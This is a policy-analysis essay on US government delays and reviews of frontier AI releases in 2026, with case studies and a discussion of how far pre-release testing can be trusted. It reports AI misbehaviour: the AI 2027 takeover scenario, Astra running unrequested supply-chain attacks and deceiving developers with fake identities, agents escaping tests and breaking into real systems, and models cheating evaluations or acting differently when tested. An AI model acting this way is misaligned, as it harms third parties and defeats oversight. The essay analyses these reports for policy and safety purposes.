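*AI 2027* illustrates this with a story in which a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5, and in 2030 one of its descendants kills humanity. A safety check in 2030 would be useless, and even a check on the release of Agent-5 would probably come too late, because Agent-4 would already have set its goals. The essay makes the same argument about a model that faithfully serves a handful of people who want to seize power.

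The essay adds that public access spreads the most capable AI among many people, gives independent safety researchers better models to study, and lets the public and politicians see what is coming. Access for a few chosen partners would provide only some of these benefits.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third is more speculative. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that internal models already speed up research on well-defined tasks, but that falls far short of secretly shaping a successor model's goals.

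The essay concedes that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk in the short term. It says the effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, and argues that the long-run effect is probably bad because defenders and the public learn about dangers by dealing with models as they come out. It also says that defending against a biological attack is probably harder than defending against a cyberattack, but that a developer can more easily make a model refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering the people who work on defence.

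The essay also concedes that public release helps rivals, which it calls plausibly the biggest downside. Competitors can use a public model for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs (distillation). This speeds up AI development generally and reduces the leader's advantage. The essay guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside, and suggests that safeguards could block the use of public models for frontier AI research.

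Finally, the essay accepts that delaying public release could be a good first step towards limits on internal use or development. It asks people who support delays for this reason to say so, at least to themselves. This point is important for the American scheme, because a government that has never asked a company to delay a release is unlikely to start by restricting which models the company's own staff can use.

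### A two-week delay and a three-month delay

Whether outsiders learn of a danger too late depends on how long the delay is compared with the time between models. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every two months, on 1 January, 1 March, 1 May and so on. It uses each model internally from the day it is finished, and would release it that day if nobody asked it to wait. If we number the models from January, the newest ones in use would be as follows.

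| Date | Inside the company | Public, two-week delay | Public, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May | Model 3 | Model 2 | Model 1 |
| 10 June | Model 3 | Model 3 | Model 2 |
| 10 July | Model 4 | Model 3 | Model 2 |
| 10 August | Model 4 | Model 4 | Model 3 |

With the two-week delay, the public is one model behind the company for two weeks and then level with it for about six. With the three-month delay, the public is always behind, by two models half the time and by one model the other half. If capability doubles every four months, the company's best model is twice as capable as the public's when it is two models ahead.

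A longer delay also changes the order of events. With a two-week delay, outsiders can examine Model 1 from 15 January, about six weeks before the company finishes Model 2. With a three-month delay, they first see Model 1 on 1 April, when the company has already been using Model 2 for a month. Any warning from outsiders would then come after Model 1 had helped to build Model 2. The essay's argument is therefore much stronger when the delay is longer than the time between models, which is two months in this example.

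A short delay will stop being harmless if AI speeds up research enough. If a developer finishes a new model every two weeks, a two-week delay means the public is always a full model behind.

The government's delays in the summer of 2026 were much closer to two weeks than to three months. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models and a two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6. The essay's longest example is Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February and, by its own choice, had still not released to the public four months later. But delays can add up, since a developer might voluntarily hold a model back for a month, give the government another 30 days, and then keep the model in the partner stage with no time limit.

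### A gap that helps defenders

In the internal-public gap, everyone outside the company counts as one group. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) divides outsiders into attackers and defenders, and its conclusions are more favourable to delay. In its model, a developer decides when each side gets a new AI model, and the two sides then race to exploit or repair a set of software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a working attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and wait for users to install it. The attacker can also take a shortcut by studying the repair once it is released.

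If attackers and defenders get a new AI model on the same day, both work faster, but attackers still have fewer steps to complete. If defenders get it first, they can use it while attackers still have only the previous model. Landolt and colleagues find that the outcome depends on this gap between the two sides, and that strengthening both equally can leave defenders worse off. In their theoretical model, the best head start balances the added protection against the drawbacks of postponing the public release.

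Withholding a model from everyone gives defenders no advantage, because they and the attackers both still have the previous one. Under Executive Order 14409, the 30 days of government access come before the trusted partners get the model. During those days, a hospital or a bank gains nothing unless officials or the developer pass on what they find. By this reasoning, most of the protection comes from the partner stage.

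The model has weak points. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of AI capability from a panel of language models, and they assume that attackers stay a generation behind until the public release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of open-weight AI, considers the case where attackers find a substitute. In that case, a head start helps only if the chosen defenders use the model before attackers obtain something comparable. After that, withholding the model no longer denies attackers the capability.

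AI Futures and Landolt and colleagues disagree less than it seems, because AI Futures worries about one company being far ahead of everyone else, while Landolt and colleagues want defenders to be ahead of attackers. Giving many defenders access to a model quickly, and the public more slowly, would partly serve both aims. According to the essay, permanently keeping the public a step behind might be the best protection against misuse, but it would be expensive and take great discipline. If public capability later jumped, society would be less prepared than if it had risen gradually.

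### Whether a review could cover internal use

The most direct reply to the essay is to extend the delay to the company's own use of its models. The government may have done so. Axios reported that under the unpublished August framework, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review. The framework also reportedly calls for secure storage and a detailed record of who uses each model.

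Axios did not say whose employees it meant. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, said the wording seemed to mean the developer's own staff, and noted that many earlier proposals had overlooked internal deployment. Blaze Media (2026) wrote "AI company employees" without hedging, but it was retelling the Axios report, so it is not independent confirmation.

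The phrase could also refer to government employees. The order on the White House website makes government access subject to "insider-risk" protections, along with cybersecurity and intellectual-property requirements. A developer would ask for secure storage and access logs before giving officials its most valuable product. This reading fits the order at least as well as Nolan's, and it would not affect internal deployment. In September, CBS News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the review of the company's Astra model "productive". He is not reported to have said whether OpenAI's staff had to stop using the model.

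If the limit does apply to developers' staff, the internal-public gap would stop growing during the review, and the delay could slow the development of the next model. In the example above, a full 30-day ban would take away about half of the two months in which each model is the company's newest. The limit might also start too late, because officials want models that are nearly ready for release, and staff may have used a model for weeks by then. A 30-day review just before Anthropic opened Mythos to partners in April would have started in March, after internal use had begun. Since the scheme is voluntary, a burdensome limit on staff also gives a developer a reason to stay out of it.

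*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests a more radical change in a footnote. When a model is close to automating AI research, the company would release it to the public before using it for that research internally. Outsiders could then find problems before the model helped build its successor, but attackers and rivals would also get the model early.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use is hard to regulate. A public release happens on a particular day, and customers, researchers and journalists notice it. A company can change an internal model continuously, connect it to other systems and give it wide permissions without any outsider seeing. Among the rules the paper examines, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require regular summaries of risks from internal use, but leave important terms undefined and provide no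 independent way to check the summaries. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be enforceable only after a company had released its system externally.

Governments could ask for information about internal use without stopping it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safety measures apply and who is responsible. These reports would address the essay's worry that outsiders see the danger late, and they would not delay any release. However, they would not prevent theft. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that someone can steal a model's parameters as long as the company holds them, even if it has stopped using the model.

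The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to controls that monitor models during training as well as deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that they are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and the companies are to run the controls themselves.

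## What happened to the models held back in 2026

As far as the public knows, the US government held back models from two companies in 2026. In June it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from the public, and OpenAI did so for 13 days. Officials also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but there is no good evidence that the tests delayed either model. The companies themselves chose the longest delays of the year.

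### Mythos Preview: a delay without an order

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and in April the company opened it only to the partners in Project Glasswing. The public got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. Anthropic calls Fable 5 a Mythos-class model with safeguards, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The public waited about two months longer than the partners and 105 days longer than Anthropic's staff.

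Anthropic spent part of that time on safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own teams then spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

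No official had asked for this delay. Anthropic knew what it was waiting for and could end the wait when it thought the safeguards were good enough. Neither was true of the delays the government caused in June.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a recall after release

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

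The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Knowing where users were would not have helped much, since the order covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. Greenberg Traurig adds that many requests reach a model through other companies' software. A sales tool at an American firm, for example, might pass on requests from employees in several countries without Anthropic dealing with them directly.

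According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic tested the reported method and found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. It concluded that the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The government has not published its own assessment, so this account comes only from Anthropic, which had a great deal at stake in the dispute.

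Anthropic and the government then worked on a fix for about two weeks. The company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards with and without the new classifier, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's view of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with withdrawing the model. The people who issued the directive may have relied on other evidence or applied a stricter standard. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

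The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. The first Mythos 5 users had waited 14 days, and the public had been without Fable 5 for 19. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos 5 access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

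So the version with fewer safeguards returned first, to users whom the government trusted. This makes sense if the main danger is misuse, but it also means the original order took a defensive tool away from the people best placed to use it. Even the National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Mythos (Financial Express, *Trump admin asks OpenAI to ‘stagger’ GPT 5.6 release*).

Anthropic made several commitments as part of the settlement:

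- When a new model materially advances capabilities that matter for national security, the government will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant ways round its safeguards and about patterns of misuse, and will share the new safeguards for independent testing.
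- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* gives details of a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly sent Anthropic. In it, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the government on future releases, and to report malicious activity. Some of these commitments continued what Anthropic was already doing.

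Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures. It would score how much a failure adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the June finding would have scored low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. No such scale existed in June, so officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether the finding justified a recall.

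### What a recall can show

Officials helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the government still withdrew the model three days after its release. A longer review might or might not have found the method that Amazon's researchers reported. Anthropic expects people to keep finding minor gaps in any model's safeguards, and argues that if each one led to a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

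The case shows that the government can stop a model in a single evening without a new law or a finished review scheme, even one that had hundreds of millions of users by Anthropic's count. It also shows that a developer can build a new safeguard and have the government test it in under three weeks, which helps in judging whether a 30-day review is long enough to fix anything.

The recall of Fable 5 is weak evidence of the harm done by a delay before release, because customers had already begun to build the model into their software when it was withdrawn. People waiting for a new model can keep using the old one. The known benefit of the recall is also small. It closed one gap and led to commitments that may matter more than the new classifier. On 12 June Anthropic said it had not heard of any case in which bypassing the safeguards had led to a harmful result, but three days of public use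 is too short a time for that to be very reassuring.

### GPT-5.6: a delay before release

The GPT-5.6 case is closer to what Executive Order 14409 describes. Before launching the three models (Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna), OpenAI showed the government their capabilities and its release plans. On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would begin with a limited preview at the government's request. According to a report by The Information, relayed by Financial Express, the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sam Altman had told staff about the request two days before the announcement.

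Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who got access. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes officials "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's own announcement refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which is weaker than needing approval for each one. Altman's public complaint fits Stan's account better. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

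Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access to the preview through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports around 20 organisations with government approval. OpenAI did not name them. The preview was open only to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), so foreign companies that defend their own networks could not take part.

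OpenAI objected to this too. It said such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to the request because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

The reported reason was that GPT-5.6 raised the same cybersecurity concerns as Anthropic's models. OpenAI's results give some support to this. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete, working one on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest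 level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

It is less clear why the public had to wait for Terra and Luna. OpenAI describes Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which was already public, and half the price. The Center for AI Safety notes that neither model advances the frontier. But OpenAI also reported that the cyber abilities of all three models improve strongly with more time to reason, which might have worried officials. Perhaps the government cared only about Sol and OpenAI preferred to release the three together.

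During the preview, OpenAI kept testing the safeguards. Outside experts kept trying to break them, and the company could use the partners' experience to find out how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate work. The government ran its own further tests. On 8 July, Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch* cited an Axios report that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch after this testing. Republic World's *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 for Everyone After US Delayed Release* drew on the same report but said the White House gave approval, and mentioned extra meetings as well as safety evaluations. Neither article explains what officials tested, what they found, or whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

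OpenAI released all three models on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. If capability doubles every four months, a 13-day delay puts public capability about 7% below where it would otherwise have been. The government may not have caused the whole delay, because OpenAI might have started with a short preview anyway. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing the models in phases partly because it was itself uncertain how people might use them.

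The delay also came at a different stage from the one in the executive order. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6 while the public waited, and the order sets no time limit for that stage. Officials also cleared the model before the framework was due. None of the reports mentions any limit on OpenAI's staff, but the June directive to Anthropic covered that company's foreign employees.

### GPT-6 Astra: a company pause and a government review

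Two things happened to OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in the weeks before its release, and it is easy to confuse them.

OpenAI imposed a security pause on itself. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also put a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These measures restricted training and internal use, which the government's request over GPT-5.6 apparently did not cover.

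The government reviewed Astra separately. Altman called that review "productive", a clear change of tone from June, although his company has good reason to be polite because it needs officials' goodwill for its next release. No dates or results are public, and outsiders cannot check the review against the August framework because the framework is unpublished.

OpenAI began offering Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. If officials took the full 30 days before that first release, they would have started on 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced its stricter controls. The review could then have run alongside the company's own pause without adding to the delay. OpenAI may instead have been ready sooner and had to wait for the government, and Altman's remark does not show which happened.

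### Gemini 4 Argon: a restricted start

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), a post on the company's blog, described the model as "rolling out soon". At first only a small group of testers and partners could use it. Google said it would release the model more widely once it had finished testing with US government agencies and trusted partners, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced that developers, businesses and consumers could use it. The restricted period lasted 13 days, as long as the one for GPT-5.6.

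Google seems to have chosen this delay, with government testing as part of the plan. There is no report of an order or a request like the one OpenAI received. Argon may therefore be the best example of the scheme working as its supporters intended, with a developer volunteering its model while partners try it out. But Google may have expected a request if it did not volunteer, and it has not said whether the agencies or the partners needed the full 13 days.

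Google's models were delayed much longer, but no report has linked that delay to government review. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* describes the release as coming "after months of delays". Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and abandoned it in September. Demis Hassabis had also stepped aside as head of its DeepMind laboratory, and several leaders of the Gemini team had left. Attributing every late model of 2026 to government review would considerably overstate how much review delayed releases.

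Google has not announced any change to Argon that resulted from the testing. It gives vetted security specialists a version without the cyber safeguards through its Fairwind Program, and on 13 October it said it would admit hundreds more partners. The other early users included the consulting firm Deloitte and the legal information company LexisNexis, which shows that a partner stage serves commercial purposes too. After the general release, people with free accounts still could not use Argon, as Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted.

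### Delays that companies chose in the autumn

After Astra, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back further models without any reported government order. In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that the company was postponing the public release of its latest model and limiting employees' use of it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company's researchers would have six more weeks, until about 11 January 2027, to improve the safeguards, and Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by then was unsatisfactory. He explained that the classifiers for detecting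 misuse did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The announcement came after a summer in which models from several companies had escaped their test environments and in some cases broken into real systems.

This delay is over twice as long as the one for GPT-5.6, and it covers more. Anthropic's limits on its own staff partly address the objection in *Beware delaying public deployment* that a company can keep using a withheld model to build the next one. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train future models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's, so at least some outsiders can examine the model during the wait.

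Amodei hopes that competitors will follow Anthropic's example, but he also suggested that the company would not hold back while they overtook it. A delay that one company can end when its rivals move ahead offers less protection than its length suggests. Amodei would like a law that lets CAISI, under its new name, decide when a pause is necessary.

### The cases compared

| Model | Period held back | Length | Who caused it | Known result |
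|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April to 9 June, when the public got Fable 5 | About two months after partners | Anthropic | More work on safeguards before Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | Commerce Department, by order | New classifier, commitments to the government |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June to 26 June for the first US organisations | 14 days, longer for others | Commerce Department, by order | Early return for critical infrastructure |
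| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | White House offices, by request | None published |
| GPT-6 Astra | August to early September | Unknown | OpenAI; the effect of the government review is unclear | Stricter internal controls |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September to 13 October | 13 days | Google, with government testing | None published |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | From October | Indefinite | OpenAI | Planned release shelved |
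| Anthropic's latest model | From 30 November | Six weeks or more | Anthropic | Limits on staff use, work on classifiers |

The government clearly caused a delay in only two episodes, one of them a recall. Both began in June, before the agencies had finished their framework. No release delay has been confirmed under the finished framework, so these cases are better evidence of how officials improvised than of how the framework works now.

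The published evidence also comes mostly from the companies. The public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only because Anthropic reported it, and Anthropic would have had less reason to report an unfavourable one. For GPT-5.6, the only evidence is a second-hand report that officials were satisfied. Officials may have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, but their silence means outsiders cannot tell whether a review found a serious problem.

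No one can observe what would have happened without the delays. If no major attack involving GPT-5.6 took place in the summer, the 13-day delay may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. Fable 5 allows a partial check, because Anthropic could run the reported method on weaker models that were still available. The results suggest that the shutdown denied attackers very little. A similar check for GPT-5.6 would need to establish whether the testers found a weakness that OpenAI fixed before 9 July. The government could publish the answer, without technical details, now that the model has been public for months.

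## What testers and defenders gain from a few weeks

A delay is useful only if someone uses the time. Testers can use it to learn what a model can do and to look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Defenders can use it to repair the software that the model might attack. Testing fits fairly well into a few weeks if the tests already exist, but most repairs take longer.

### What fits into a review

Running an existing test is quick. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A model starts on one machine with no login details for the company's systems and must take administrative control of the research network. AISI planted no route for it to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra took a median of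 42.6 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The time needed for a set of runs depends on testers' access to the model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours take less than a day if testers can start them all at once, but nearly eight days if they run them one after another. At GPT-6 Astra's pace, twelve consecutive runs would take three weeks. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly hit its usage cap. For them, better access might help more than extra days.

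The number of runs matters most for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 30% of runs, testers have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs. If it does so in 1% of runs, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing it in ten runs, and need about 300 runs for a 95% chance.

Testers can also attack a model's safeguards within a few weeks. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), the time AISI's specialists needed to find a universal bypass rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. They still found some way past every system they tested. A review is therefore much better at showing that safeguards are weak than at showing that they are strong. Testers found no universal bypass in Fable 5 in thousands of hours, yet the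 government withdrew the model over a narrower one.

Building a new test takes months. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, Engadget reported. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. When models outgrow a test, a 30-day review is too short to build a replacement, so testers need to have a harder one ready beforehand. Some harder tests exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The company found a sharp rise in ability, but Astra solved none of the challenges in the top tier.

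Some questions may remain unanswered however long the review lasts. AISI can check whether a new model repeats the failures of earlier ones, but it calls spotting entirely new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

### Time, money and staff

Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, where they once got weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed this to the work being voluntary. Companies choose whom to let in, so testers "have to stay on their good side" and can't easily demand more time. A delay requested by the government could give them more time, but Executive Order 14409 provides for up to 30 days of access for the government and does not guarantee any for independent testers.

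The government's own testers have little money. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. Zvi Mowshowitz puts it at $15 million in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* and mentions a proposal for $84 million. Good tests could use up much of the current budget. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cyber benchmark would need unpublished software flaws costing $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10 to 20% of the lower budget estimate. CAISI has also had turnover among its directors, which money alone would not end.

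### What testing before release has found

Most of the published results come from AISI, since CAISI has halted its public reports. AISI's clearest finding concerns GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before release without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs, without being asked to. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

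AISI then changed the instructions to restrict the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often sent a request for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval.

Unlike in AISI's test, Astra had done better than Sol in OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both results could be right, because the tasks were different, but someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have expected Astra to do better in AISI's test too. This is a good reason for outsiders, as well as the developer, to test a model.

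No public account suggests that AISI's finding changed the release. OpenAI began offering Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, and AISI published its own post on 28 September. OpenAI required extra safeguards before the release but attributed them to its own investigation, in which Astra broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI may also have seen AISI's results privately and acted on them.

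The Zero Energy results also came out late. AISI published them on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That warning contained no technical secrets and would have been more useful before the release.

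The results also need some discounting because the simulated network had no security staff watching it, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

One older case did lead to repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them into an attack that worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the session. Early access had helped CAISI's team understand the product, but the team found the flaws after the release, and OpenAI did not have to delay anything for this work.

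A review may also make later models safer, even if it changes nothing about the model being reviewed. OpenAI, for example, checked Astra against the bypasses that testers had found in earlier rounds.

### Why a passed test proves less than it seems

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour may be a response to being tested. AISI named this as the main limitation of its Astra results, and OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with its own results. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which means a high score may come from a shortcut the model found.

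The tested model may also differ from the one that customers get. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer version under the same name. The newer one completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Testers can avoid this mismatch by waiting for a version close to release, but then the developer has less time to fix what they find. Safeguards can change even more easily, so a result from June may be a poor guide to the filters in use in September.

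Even with the version fixed, the result depends on how much computing power testers let the model use. AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Partly for this reason, it described the Zero Energy results as a minimum. A hurried test that allows little computing power is likely to make a model look safer than it is.

Testing carries its own risk. The July breach of Hugging Face happened during an OpenAI evaluation, and AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own tests, agents acted against real people and organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, concludes that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Some testers therefore want to examine models during training, which would also give developers more time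 to respond.

### Defenders find flaws faster than they fix them

Early access protects people only if defenders repair their software, and users install the repairs, before attackers get a comparable model.

Project Glasswing is the largest trial of this idea so far. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

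By October the numbers were much larger. Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scanning had found 5,500 more. More than 33,000 were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partner data came from only 33 organisations, and that they and others had released a little over 9,300 patches. That is about 7% of the total if each patch closes one flaw, but the true share could be higher because one patch can close several.

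Anthropic publishes more detail about open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. On 22 May its dashboard listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched, or 6%, according to a copy quoted in a message on Openwall (2026). The 2 November version from Anthropic (2026) lists 5,087 reported and 629 patched, or 12%. Among the most serious flaws, maintainers had already patched 75 of 530, or 14%, in May. A flaw counts as patched once the maintainer has released a repair, which many users may not have installed.

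Too few people are available to review and repair the flaws that models find. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Under these conditions, another month of early access would mostly add to the backlog.

Companies can fix flaws faster when the code is their own. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But Opus 4.7 was already publicly available, so defenders can do some of this work without anyone holding back a better model.

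Critics doubt that Glasswing has achieved much. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called it a big problem that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service.

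The figure of 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck itself found 442 published vulnerability records that it could trace to Anthropic, and Anthropic's dashboard for the same date shows 629 patches. The jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, is weak evidence for VulnCheck's inference that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump does suggest that the early totals were inflated.

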